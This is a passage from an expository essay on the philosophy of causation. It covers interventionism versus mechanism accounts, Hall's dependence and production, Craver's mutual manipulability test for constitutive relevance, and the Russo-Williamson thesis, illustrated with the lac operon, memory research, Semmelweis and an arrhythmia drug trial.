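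Verbs like "bind" or "block" describe each step, but not the overall relation between allolactose and the enzymes. Allolactose doesn't act on the genes or transfer energy to them in any obvious way. It only removes an obstacle. Biologists still regard it as what switches production on, which Woodward can explain by the fact that changing whether lactose is present changes whether the cell makes the enzymes.

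Experiments on the separate parts support the model too. Mutant cells that make no working repressor produce the enzymes with or without lactose, which we would not expect if allolactose had to switch the genes on directly. In another experiment, cells with defective genes for both the repressor and one of the enzymes received working copies of both genes. They made the enzyme for a while and then stopped, presumably because enough repressor had built up to block the gene.

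Ibuprofen presents a similar difficulty, because the path from the blocked enzyme to the fall in temperature includes an absence. Anyone who insists that causes must produce their effects by pushing, pulling or binding will have trouble saying that the drug causes the temperature to fall.

### Two rocks and a fighter escort

Ned Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, thinks these disputes arise because the word "cause" covers two relations. One event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event *produces* another if it helps to bring it about. Usually both relations hold, but Hall describes cases in which only one does.

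In the best-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a moment earlier, and her rock shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect as well, so the bottle would have shattered without her. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet her throw plainly caused it and Billy's did not. Without her throw, the bottle might have shattered slightly later or into different pieces, but affecting such details isn't enough to make something a cause. A gust of wind that nudges her rock also affects them, and we wouldn't call the wind a cause of the shattering. The philosopher Stephen Yablo suggested a variant that removes even these differences, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors and an engine. Suzy's throw still causes the shattering, although the Smart Rock would have broken the bottle in exactly the same way at the same instant if her rock had strayed at all.

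In the other case, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from the shot to the bomber. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. Allolactose also acts by double prevention when it disables the repressor.

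Hall's informal polling suggests that people disagree about whether Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing. His argument therefore relies on three principles that fit ordinary cases of causation:

- A continuous chain of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect. No such chain leads from the dogfight to the bomber.
- Whether one event causes another depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on the surroundings. But suppose the enemy's base had been about to order the pilot home. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight would be just as before, yet the bombing would no longer depend on the shot.
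- A cause of a cause is a cause of the final effect. The enemy pilot's alarm clock got him up in time for his patrol, so Billy's shot depended on the alarm. The bombing depended on the shot. If dependence is causation, the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing, which is absurd.

Hall argues that production satisfies all three principles and that dependence violates each of them. But dependence allows omissions to be causes, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it.

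Glennan and others who rely on activities can easily handle the rock case. A throw, a flight and an impact connect Suzy to the broken bottle, and no such process connects Billy to it. The dogfight is much harder for them. They could deny that Billy's shot is a cause, but then they should also deny that allolactose is one. According to Craver, Glennan's solution is to put the *lac* operon in a "black box" and treat the whole as productive. Craver objects that this concerns how we think about the operon, whereas Glennan set out to explain how things in the world are connected.

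An interventionist, by contrast, counts Billy's shot as a cause, because changing whether he fires changes whether the bombing happens. One problem is that this makes causes very common. If dependence is enough for causation, the causes of Hall's typing include the failure of a meteorite to hit the house.

With the rocks, the simplest test gives the wrong answer, because stopping Suzy's throw leaves the bottle just as broken. A structural causal model with more steps does better. Let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

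- Suzy's hit := Suzy's throw
- Billy's hit := 1 if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, otherwise 0
- Shattering := 1 if either rock hits, otherwise 0

In the actual case, Suzy and Billy both throw, but only Suzy's rock hits the bottle. Under do(Suzy's throw = 0), Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But if we also hold Billy's hit at its actual value, with do(Suzy's throw = 0, Billy's hit = 0), the bottle survives. Suzy's throw therefore makes a difference once we hold the other path fixed. Billy's throw makes no difference when we hold Suzy's hit at its actual value, because the bottle then shatters whether he throws or not.

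The repair works, but the second rule includes the fact that Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model with only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy's and Billy's throws would have the same role. To get the right verdict, the interventionist has to know the steps between the throws and the shattering, which a mechanist would require from the start.

Another question is what we may hold fixed. Hall imagines a second escort who would have shot the enemy down had Billy missed. Most of us would still give Billy some credit. If the second escort is replaced with an invulnerable shield around the bomber, Hall finds it a great strain to credit Billy, although the pattern of dependence is the same. Hall's tentative explanation is that it is natural to hold fixed that the second escort never fires, but unnatural to suppose that the shield fails to stop a missile.

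### Is interventionism circular?

Critics also object more generally that Woodward's account of causation seems to assume what it should explain, because intervening on X means causing X to change. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this, if anything, understates how much the idea of an intervention depends on causation, since the other conditions on an intervention are causal too. He therefore gives up on reducing causal claims to non-causal ones.

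He denies that this makes the account useless. To find out whether X causes Y, we need to know about other causal relations, but not about that one. In the fever trial, researchers had to know that random assignment determined who got ibuprofen and did not itself affect anyone's temperature. They did not have to know whether ibuprofen lowers temperature. If experiments required researchers to know the answer beforehand, no one could learn it from them. Pearl's definition is more open to the charge, because the rules that an intervention on X must leave unchanged include any rule linking X to Y. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock define interventions differently partly for this reason.

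Woodward adds that his theory can't be empty, because it conflicts with rival theories. He counts omissions and double prevention as causation, while Salmon's later view, on which causes transfer something like energy or momentum, excludes them.

I find this convincing as an account of how people use some causal knowledge to get more, but it doesn't explain what causation is in terms of anything simpler. Glennan develops this point by asking how, at the most basic level, anyone knows that they have changed X and nothing else. He thinks they need an account of how the change came about and what shielded X from other influences. He is right that they need causal knowledge, but they often don't need to know much about mechanisms. A researcher who assigns patients to treatments by lot must know that the draw doesn't depend on the patients' health, but doesn't need to know how the machine that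 draws the lots works.

### One relation or two?

Neither notion replaces the other, so Hall's pluralism is attractive. He shows that the two relations, dependence and production, have different uses. Suppose all you want is for your team to win. If you sit out, they will certainly win. If you play, they will probably lose, but if they do win, you will have helped produce the victory. You should sit out, so dependence is the relation that matters for rational decisions. But for an electron now to be the same electron as a moment ago, its earlier state must have helped produce its later one, and dependence alone is not enough.

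Explanations draw on both dependence and production. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, but trips over a root and arrives too late. We would cite Suzy's throw to explain what led up to the breakage, and Billy's trip to explain why the window broke even though he had set out to stop her. Similarly, a drug trial measures dependence while a biochemist traces production, though this doesn't settle whether a science needs both.

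Hall also tries to explain production. He looks for a set of earlier events that would have been enough for the effect had nothing else been happening, and from which no event could be removed. If there is only one such set at each earlier moment, and tracing back through the moments in between gives consistent results, its members are the producers. With two rocks in the air there are two such sets, so the test can't identify the producers. But in a scene without Billy there is only one, and it contains Suzy's throw. Her throw and the flight of her rock are nearly the same in both scenes, so her throw counts as a producer in both. Hall limits this proposal to deterministic laws and calls it speculative. Even on this account, production depends on what *would* have happened had only certain events occurred.

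A more awkward difficulty is that production may depend on the level of description. Hall describes a box that fires only when it receives signals from both c and d. At that level, c and d together produce the firing. But inside the box, the signal from d may only block something that would have stopped the signal from c. Hall concludes that d is a producer at one level of description and not at the other. This lends some support to Glennan's black box, but it conflicts with the idea that production is the relation that holds regardless of how anyone describes it.

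Some philosophers want to keep a single relation. Yuval Abrams argues in the dissertation *Production, not Dependence* that causation is production, and that dependence belongs to the theory of explanation. On this view, the facts about dependence follow from the full set of productive causes. Hall had considered a similar view and resisted it, partly because he could not see how omissions could produce anything. In the lecture *Causal Reality*, Strevens proposes that there is one kind of causal "stuff" and two levels of talk about it. This resembles his earlier theory of explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it. Physics supplies every influence on an event, and an explanation keeps only those that made a difference to whether it happened. When a window breaks, most of the physical detail affects only how it breaks, so the explanation leaves it out.

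Recent work has not settled on one theory of causation. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys theories based on laws, probabilities, powers, counterfactuals, interventions and mechanisms, and finds that none gives a complete reduction, though some can complement one another. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, asks what causation must be like for the techniques of causal inference to succeed, and argues that theories based on probability alone cannot explain their success.

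In practice, mechanists and interventionists are closer than their theories suggest. Craver uses parts of Woodward's account to say what the causal relations inside a mechanism are and which components belong to it.

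## How do experiments show that a part belongs to a mechanism?

When something touches the head of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the worm backs away. Biologists know every neuron in its body, but only some of those neurons belong to the mechanism for backing away. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a mechanism and the parts that belong to it. Since 2007, philosophers have mostly discussed it in terms of a test that Craver built from Woodward's idea of an intervention.

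### Explaining from before and from within

Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which trace the earlier causes of something, from constitutive explanations, which describe its inner workings. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) gives the example of the kidney, which regulates the concentration of the blood. An etiological explanation might describe how kidneys evolved or how they develop. A constitutive explanation would describe how the filters and tubules in a kidney work together now.

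Experiments that identify causes can't easily be used to identify parts, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. A touch can cause a neuron to fire, but the firing is part of the worm's response and so can't cause the whole response. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) makes the same point about a single nerve impulse. The rise in voltage that begins the impulse causes the later fall, but it can't cause the whole impulse, because it would then also be causing itself. Most mechanists therefore hold that constitutive relevance is not a kind of causation.

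### Mutual manipulability

Craver's 2007 test is known as mutual manipulability. An activity of some component is constitutively relevant to what a system does if:

1. The component is part of the system.
2. Some intervention on the component's activity changes the behaviour of the whole.
3. Some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes the component's activity.

The second and third conditions must hold in the circumstances we want to explain, and the interventions must meet Woodward's requirements. Craver added that a component is irrelevant if neither kind of intervention has an effect. If only one does, the component's relevance remains undecided.

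Requiring both directions helps exclude background conditions. A person needs a beating heart to complete a word puzzle, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism for solving puzzles. The requirement excludes the heart if working on the puzzle leaves the heartbeat unchanged.

### Three experiments on memory

*Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) describes three kinds of experiment that link a whole to its parts. Its examples come from research on the hippocampus, a brain structure that animals need to remember places.

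In an activation experiment, researchers activate the whole mechanism and record what a part does. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky did this in 1971 by recording from neurons in the hippocampus while rats moved through a maze. Some cells fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular place facing a particular direction. Later researchers recorded from 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict the rat's path from the recordings alone. But as Craver points out, this does not show that the rat uses these cells to navigate, because something else might cause both the firing and the navigation, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm.

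In an interference experiment, researchers disable a part and observe how the behavior of the whole changes. In 1996, teams at MIT, Columbia and Caltech studied mice with genetic changes that affected the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving side of many synapses, or the processes it sets off. The receptor lets calcium into a neuron when a signal arrives while that neuron is already active. The calcium starts a chain of reactions that strengthens the synapse, which is called long-term potentiation. In one set of experiments, the researchers deleted a gene for the receptor only in a region of the hippocampus called CA1. The mice had trouble with spatial learning, and their hippocampal cells represented space less accurately. Confining the deletion to one region made the result much easier to interpret, since mice that lack the gene throughout their bodies die soon after birth.

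In a stimulation experiment, researchers boost a part and see whether the whole responds. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues tested mice that made extra amounts of an NMDA receptor component that is more common in young animals. These mice did better than ordinary mice on several tests of learning and memory. This makes it less likely that the 1996 deletion impaired memory only through general damage to the cells, since such damage would not explain why more of the component improves memory.

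### A whole cannot change by itself

An activation experiment seems to violate Woodward's condition that an intervention must not change the effect by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. Philosophers call an intervention that violates this condition "fat-handed", by analogy with a hand too thick to press one key at a time.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate the problem with *Mimosa*, a plant that moves its leaves when someone touches it. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure inside the cells drops and their tissue collapses. The leaf movement can't change unless something in the cells changes too, a relation philosophers call supervenience. Anything that causes the movement therefore also causes some change in the cells. There are three ways this could happen:

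- The touch causes the movement, which then causes the change in the cells.
- The touch causes the change in the cells, which then causes the movement.
- The touch causes both, by separate routes.

In the first two, a whole and its parts cause one another, which most mechanists deny. In the third, the touch reaches the cells by a route that bypasses the movement, which makes it a fat-handed intervention. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that no one can perform the required kind of intervention on any mechanism. If mutual manipulability is necessary for constitutive relevance, it follows that no mechanism has any parts. Craver and colleagues reply that mutual manipulability was only ever a sufficient condition, but if nothing can meet that condition, it can't be used to show that a part belongs to a mechanism.

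Better technique would not solve this problem, because a whole always overlaps with its parts. In the fever trial, by contrast, nurses could stop fanning the treated patients. Craver and colleagues therefore think the term "fat-handed" is misleading here, because it normally describes an intervention that disturbs two independent variables, either of which might be responsible for the result.

### Can a new definition of intervention help?

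One reply is that parts and wholes do cause one another. The philosopher Bert Leuridan argued in 2012 that anyone who adopts Woodward's theory should hold this view. But it implies causal loops in which a thing and its parts influence each other instantly, which few mechanists have been willing to accept.

Woodward amended his definition in 2011 to handle variables that depend on one another in non-causal ways. Under the new definition, an intervention on X may also change the variables on which X supervenes. Touching the *Mimosa* then counts as an intervention on its movement, even though the touch also affects the cells. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that combining the amended theory with Craver's account leads to a contradiction. If interventions on the movement change the cells and interventions on the cells change the movement, then each is a cause of the other under the amended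 theory, whereas Craver holds that neither causes the other.

Baumgartner and Gebharter remove the contradiction by requiring that a change in the cause can come strictly before the change in the effect. The drop in pressure and the movement of the leaf overlap in time, so neither causes the other. The theory is now consistent, but the experiments are much weaker evidence, because if a touch causes two things separately, they will vary together whether or not one is part of the other.

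Their solution is to treat the fat hand as evidence. If researchers keep looking for a way to move the leaf without affecting the cells, and every method they find affects the cells too, the best explanation is that the changes in the cells are part of the movement. Otherwise, someone should eventually have found a way to cause the movement alone. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (Romero 2015) also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how parts and wholes are related without treating them as causes of each other.

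This is a reasonable way to get evidence from an experiment that breaks Woodward's original rules. But it relies on a search that has so far failed, so a single new method could overturn the conclusion. Baumgartner and Gebharter also acknowledge that they have not checked whether scientists reason this way.

### From input to output

Craver and colleagues have since revised the test so that nobody has to intervene on a whole. They describe the behaviour of the worm as a process with an input, the touch, and an output, the backward movement. To show that a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, researchers would need three results:

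- If they touch the worm's head while silencing ALML, the worm doesn't back away, or does so differently.
- If they stimulate ALML directly, the worm backs away.
- If they touch the head and the worm backs away, ALML becomes active.

The neuron's activity must also be of the same kind, and within overlapping ranges, in all three. Extreme stimulation, for example, can kill ALML, which brushing the worm with a hair cannot do. The effects of extreme stimulation therefore don't show what the neuron does after a normal touch.

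Each of these is an ordinary causal experiment, because the touch, the firing and the movement are distinct events. Together they are meant to show that the neuron's activity lies causally between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues argue that this is what constitutive relevance is. The idea draws on Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014).

The revision answers the charge of incoherence, but Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that it gives up too much. Explaining a whole by its parts was supposed to differ from explaining an effect by its causes, but under the revision it seems to be causal explanation with the intermediate steps filled in. This is a serious loss for anyone who wanted a separate, non-causal kind of explanation, but it matters much less to a biologist who wants to know which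 neurons carry the signal.

Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case that passes all the tests although no signal ever travels through the part. The input has a second route to the output, a bypass, and the system behaves differently under three background conditions:

| Condition | What the part does | What the output needs | Test that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always on | The part and the bypass | Silencing the part |
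| 2 | Always off unless stimulated | The part | Stimulating the part |
| 3 | Follows the input | The bypass | Recording from the part |

The part responds to the input only under condition 3, where the output doesn't depend on the part. Running all three tests under the same condition would expose the problem, but that isn't always easy. The research on the hippocampus, for example, combined recordings from rats with genetic experiments on mice, so researchers need further evidence to show that the results describe one mechanism.

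Another objection is that the revised test can't exclude anything. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks. In 2007 Craver ruled out this increase as a component of the mechanism because preventing it would not stop people from performing the task. Under the revised test, failing one experiment doesn't show that something is not a component. His original test did not strictly settle the case either, since performing the task does change the blood flow. Baumgartner and Casini want a criterion that can exclude parts as well as include them, but it would have to avoid excluding parts that contribute to the task and have a backup.

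### When removing a part changes nothing

Most people have two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself. Removing one usually makes no detectable difference to the concentration, even though that kidney had been helping to regulate it. This is an example of redundancy, in which a backup is already present and often already working. Redundancy differs from compensation, in which the rest of the system changes to make up for the loss.

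Research on memory provides an example of compensation. Many neuroscientists believed that an enzyme called PKMζ maintains long-term memories, partly because injecting a supposed inhibitor of the enzyme erased them. In 2013, two teams reported that mice born without the gene for PKMζ had normal learning and memory, so the enzyme seemed unnecessary.

Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2016. They found that in the mice without PKMζ, a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ, remained active during long-term potentiation. They then used short strands of DNA to block the production of PKMζ in the hippocampus of ordinary mice, which disrupted lasting potentiation and long-term spatial memory. The strands didn't have this effect on mice without the gene, which suggests that they worked by blocking PKMζ and not through some side effect. A drug against the related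 enzyme impaired memory in the mice without PKMζ but not in ordinary mice.

This case resembles the two rocks thrown at a bottle. A simplified model needs only two rules:

- Backup := 1 if PKMζ has been missing since before birth, otherwise 0
- Memory := 1 if either PKMζ or the backup is active, otherwise 0

Deleting the gene turns on the backup, so memory survives. Blocking PKMζ in an adult leaves the backup at its usual value of 0, so memory fails. The deletion experiment shows that mice can remember without the enzyme, but not whether the enzyme is part of the mechanism ordinary mice use to remember.

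Baumgartner and Gebharter note that Craver's original account assumes that experimenters have prevented such responses. They can try to do so by acting before the system adjusts, or by disabling the suspected backup as well. Both methods require some knowledge of the mechanism, because researchers must have some idea of how long the adjustment takes or suspect that a backup exists.

A test can also miss a part that has no backup. Craver and colleagues describe the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle. But nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change it. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component. Baumgartner and Casini object that something the pedalling does not affect can hardly lie causally between the pedalling and the motion. This is a good objection,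 and it suggests that "causally between" is too narrow a description of what belongs to a mechanism.

### How much detail does an explanation need?

Even when researchers agree on which parts belong to a mechanism, they may disagree about how many of them an explanation should describe. The best-known dispute concerns the nerve impulse, a brief swing in the voltage across a neuron's membrane. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of it, using measurements from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Its main equation is

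I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − E_K) + g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + g_L(V − E_L).

Here I is the total current across the membrane, V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by a small leak of other ions. Each g is the membrane's maximum conductance for those ions (how easily they can cross), and each E is the voltage at which their current stops. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and follow their own voltage-dependent rules.

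A small rise in voltage quickly increases m, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. Hodgkin and Huxley used these rules to calculate that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2 metres per second.

Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what opened and closed the routes through the membrane. They imagined that four particles all had to be in position before potassium could pass, so their equation raised n, the probability that any one particle was in position, to the fourth power. But they warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism, and that very different equations could have described their data equally well. Biologists later identified the channels as proteins and worked out how they change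 shape.

Craver has called the model a "mechanism sketch" because it leaves out how the channels work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Arnon Levy, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross have argued that an explanation can be just as good, or even better, when it omits detail. The model gives some support to this view. The current through a stretch of membrane is the sum of the currents through many channels, so the behaviour of any single channel hardly matters. The equations also predict the results of interventions. For instance, setting g_Na to zero represents the effect of tetrodotoxin, a pufferfish poison that blocks sodium channels, and makes the impulse disappear.

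Some of the disagreement is about the word "mechanism". Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, find that neuroscientists sometimes use it for almost any causal system and sometimes only for small-scale physical processes described in great detail. The narrower use often comes with the assumption that more detail always makes an explanation better. Siegel and Craver reject that assumption. They hold that a constitutive explanation must reveal something about the underlying mechanism but need not reveal everything.

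They also point out that whether a model explains anything depends on the question. The gas law helps explain why a balloon burst when someone heated it with a hair dryer, but not why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that fact more precisely. Similarly, Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain why the voltage rises and then falls during a nerve impulse, by showing how the sodium and potassium currents follow one another. They do not explain why the membrane lets more sodium through when the voltage rises, since the rule for m merely describes this. For that question, the model is a sketch that the structure of the channel proteins fills in. Adding this structure would improve an explanation of the impulse's shape only if a different structure would have changed the currents.

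## Does science need both a mechanism and an experiment?

Doctors and regulators often have to decide whether one thing causes another when they have a trial but no known mechanism, or a convincing mechanism but no trial. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argued that the health sciences rely on both kinds of evidence. Philosophers call this claim the Russo-Williamson thesis and have disputed it ever since.

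### What the thesis requires

In the version that Williamson (2019) defends in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the supposed cause and effect are "appropriately correlated" and that some mechanism links them and accounts for the correlation.

Cause A and effect B are appropriately correlated if they still vary together after we allow for all their plausible common causes, C, that is, if P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C). Establishing a claim means meeting the standards for using it as evidence in other inquiries. This takes confidence that the claim is true and that later findings will not overturn it, but the claim can still be false. Williamson suggests, for example, that researchers had established that stress was the main cause of stomach ulcers before others found that it was not. The word "normally"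 allows for cases like the two rocks and the fighter escort, in which a backup hides the correlation or the cause works through an absence.

The main argument for requiring a mechanism is that A and B can be correlated without A causing B. Williamson lists twelve other explanations. For example, researchers may measure two groups differently, or check so many outcomes that one is likely to differ by chance. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, mention that bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have risen together for largely unrelated reasons. They also mention that consumption and scrofula are correlated because both words refer to tuberculosis. Knowledge of mechanisms often helps rule out such explanations.

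A mechanism is not enough by itself either, because another mechanism may cancel its effect. Exercise burns calories, which reduces weight, but it also increases appetite, which adds weight. To find out which effect is larger, we have to weigh people who exercise. Clarke and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence to the materials in reinforced concrete, where the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension.

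### Evidence of what?

Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, points out that the thesis is ambiguous in three ways. "Mechanistic evidence" can mean evidence from a particular type of study, such as a laboratory experiment, or evidence that a mechanism exists, whatever study it comes from. The thesis also does not specify which mechanisms the evidence should concern, or how much evidence is enough. Illari concludes that the stronger versions are false but that two weaker ones are worth supporting.

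The thesis's defenders hold that researchers need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, but that one study may supply both. Researchers also need to show only that some suitable mechanism exists, not how it works. The defenders settled on this weaker version because demanding laboratory work and a full account of the mechanism would clearly be too strong. Nobody could then have established that paracetamol lowers fever, since researchers still disagree about how it works.

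A statistical study can give evidence of a mechanism, as research on aflatoxin shows. Aflatoxin is a poison from moulds that grow on foods such as peanuts and rice, and the liver turns it into a substance that binds to DNA. *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (Ghiara, 2022) describes how epidemiologists look for chemical traces of exposure and of early damage, then search for intermediate traces that correlate with both. These correlations reveal a series of steps inside the body.

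Much laboratory evidence has a similar form. Fiorentino and Dammann observe in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation* that it often consists of associations between smaller things, which suggest a path from cause to effect if we interpret them causally. For instance, the finding that a chemical raises an enzyme's activity is evidence that the chemical makes a difference to the enzyme. It may also be evidence of a mechanism by which the chemical causes a disease.

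### Can trials be enough?

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who defends evidence-based medicine, objects that doctors have accepted many treatments without knowing how they worked. His examples include aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia, and deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. Williamson questions whether comparative studies alone established these treatments, since doctors were using aspirin and anaesthesia long before systematic trials. He accepts that trials can sometimes be enough, but argues that this is compatible with the thesis because good trials can show that a mechanism exists.

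His argument works by elimination. Suppose that several large, well-run trials agree and find a large correlation between A and B, which rules out chance, bias and common causes. Suppose also that the correlation doesn't come from a shared trend over time or an overlap in meaning, and that nothing else we know counts against a mechanism. Then either A causes B or B causes A, both of which would involve a mechanism, and if A came first, A is the cause.

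This reply may defend the thesis only by making it trivial. If trials can show that a mechanism exists, researchers with good enough trials need no separate evidence of one. Williamson answers that trials rarely meet all the conditions, and that a result can be rejected for failing the condition about other knowledge. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported, partly as a joke, a randomised trial in which hospital patients who were prayed for had shorter stays and shorter fevers. The patients were ill between 1990 and 1996, but the prayer took place in 2000. We reject the result because no known mechanism could carry an effect into the past, not because of anything in the trial's design.

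One could also reject it by giving backward-acting prayer a very low probability before looking at the trial. Williamson thinks this approach can be criticized as subjective. But we would assign such a low probability mainly because we know of no possible mechanism, so the two approaches seem to rely on the same knowledge.

Smoking is a harder case for the thesis. In 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer and suggested educational campaigns and restrictions on smoking in public places. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, argues that the causal claim was established by then but the mechanism was not. He answers the possible objection that the College was only being cautious by arguing that mistaken health advice wastes money and damages public trust. He also doubts that studies of smokers could do more than make a mechanism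 plausible.

The philosopher Donald Gillies has for this reason proposed a weaker thesis, in which researchers must establish the correlation but the mechanism only has to be plausible. Wilde objects that this conflicts with another of Russo and Williamson's views, that causal claims explain things by pointing to mechanisms that actually exist. If "smoking causes lung cancer" implies that there is a mechanism, it seems odd that someone could establish the claim without establishing what it implies. Wilde looks for a solution in recent work on infallibilism, roughly the view that knowledge excludes any possibility of error.

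A simpler answer may be that once researchers have established that smoking causes cancer, they can infer that a mechanism exists without having found evidence of it beforehand. On this reading the thesis is true, but it no longer tells anyone what evidence to collect. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, comes close to this position. He denies that epidemiologists must identify a mechanism before they infer a cause, but he interprets their general causal claims as claims that some mechanism exists. Fiorentino and Dammann likewise don't think that establishing a cause requires both kinds of evidence, though they think having both is often enough.

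### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students, who also dissected corpses, trained in the first clinic, and midwives trained in the second. The clinics admitted women on alternating days, so the two groups of patients were probably similar. But many more women in the first clinic died of childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth.

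Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, came to suspect the students' hands in 1847. A colleague had died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying matter from corpses to the patients, and had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. He published these figures in 1861:

| Year | First clinic: deaths / births | Second clinic: deaths / births |
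|---|---|---|
| 1846, before the washing | 459 / 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 / 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848, first full year of washing | 45 / 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 / 3,219 (1.3%) |

The death rate fell by 10.2 percentage points in the first clinic and by 1.5 points in the second. If the first clinic's rate would also have fallen by 1.5 points without handwashing, then handwashing could explain the remaining fall of about 8.7 points. Semmelweis did not choose at random which patients were examined with washed or unwashed hands, but it is hard to think of another change that could have had such a large effect.

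Many doctors still rejected his conclusion. The germ theory of disease, which would have explained how washing helped, gained acceptance only decades later. Russo and Williamson take this as support for their thesis, because they hold that nobody had established the claim about handwashing until the mechanism was known. Broadbent thinks the claim was established before then. Wilde remarks that historical cases are often open to such conflicting descriptions.

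The two sides may partly be answering different questions. The history shows that many doctors wanted a mechanism, but not that they were right to. The figures strongly supported Semmelweis's claim that washing prevented deaths, but gave less support to his claim about matter from corpses, since chlorine could have removed something else from the students' hands. Washing also cost so little that hospitals had good reason to adopt it even if they considered neither claim established.

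### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that a treatment with a plausible mechanism can be deadly. After a heart attack, people often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives.

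The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed patients' extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it worked to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after following patients for an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers attributed 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo to irregular heartbeats.

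In the proposed mechanism, the drug suppresses the extra beats, and having fewer extra beats prevents death. Researchers had checked the first step in every patient in the comparison, but nobody had tested the second by an intervention. The extra beats might have been only a sign of a damaged heart, or they might have been dangerous while the drugs did greater harm in another way. We cannot tell which from the death figures, but they do show that these patients should not have been given the drugs.

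Williamson argues that cases like this support the thesis, which has never allowed a mechanism alone to establish a causal claim. That is correct, but it does not make the two kinds of evidence equal. When the mechanism and the trial supported different conclusions about whether the drugs saved lives, the trial was clearly more reliable.

The later drug dalcetrapib failed in a similar way. Clarke and colleagues write that it raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people at low risk of heart disease. Patients who took it also showed a small reduction in the fatty deposits in their arteries. But investigators ended a large trial in 2012 because the drug did nothing to prevent heart attacks and similar events.

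### Why evidence-based medicine puts trials first

Evidence-based medicine is a movement that asks doctors to base decisions on the best available evidence and to say explicitly what it is. Its supporters usually rank evidence in a hierarchy. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 ranking of evidence about treatments has five levels, with reviews of randomised trials at the top and "mechanism-based reasoning" at the bottom. GRADE, another widely used system, initially rates evidence from randomised trials as "high", evidence from observational studies as "low" and all other evidence as "very low".

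There are two good reasons for this order. Random assignment guards against common causes, including ones nobody has thought of. Knowing a mechanism does not, because it covers only the paths researchers have found. People also tend to find stories about mechanisms more convincing than they should. Clarke and colleagues, who want medicine to pay more attention to mechanisms, accept this point and give the example of bloodletting, which doctors justified for centuries with a mistaken theory of the body.

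The ranking allows exceptions. Under GRADE, reviewers can raise observational evidence by two levels if one group's risk is more than five times the other's and the comparison has no serious problems. In Semmelweis's first clinic, the death rate was about nine times as high in 1846 as in 1848. His evidence might therefore qualify as "high" without any mechanism, although the improvement in the second clinic would be a reason for caution.

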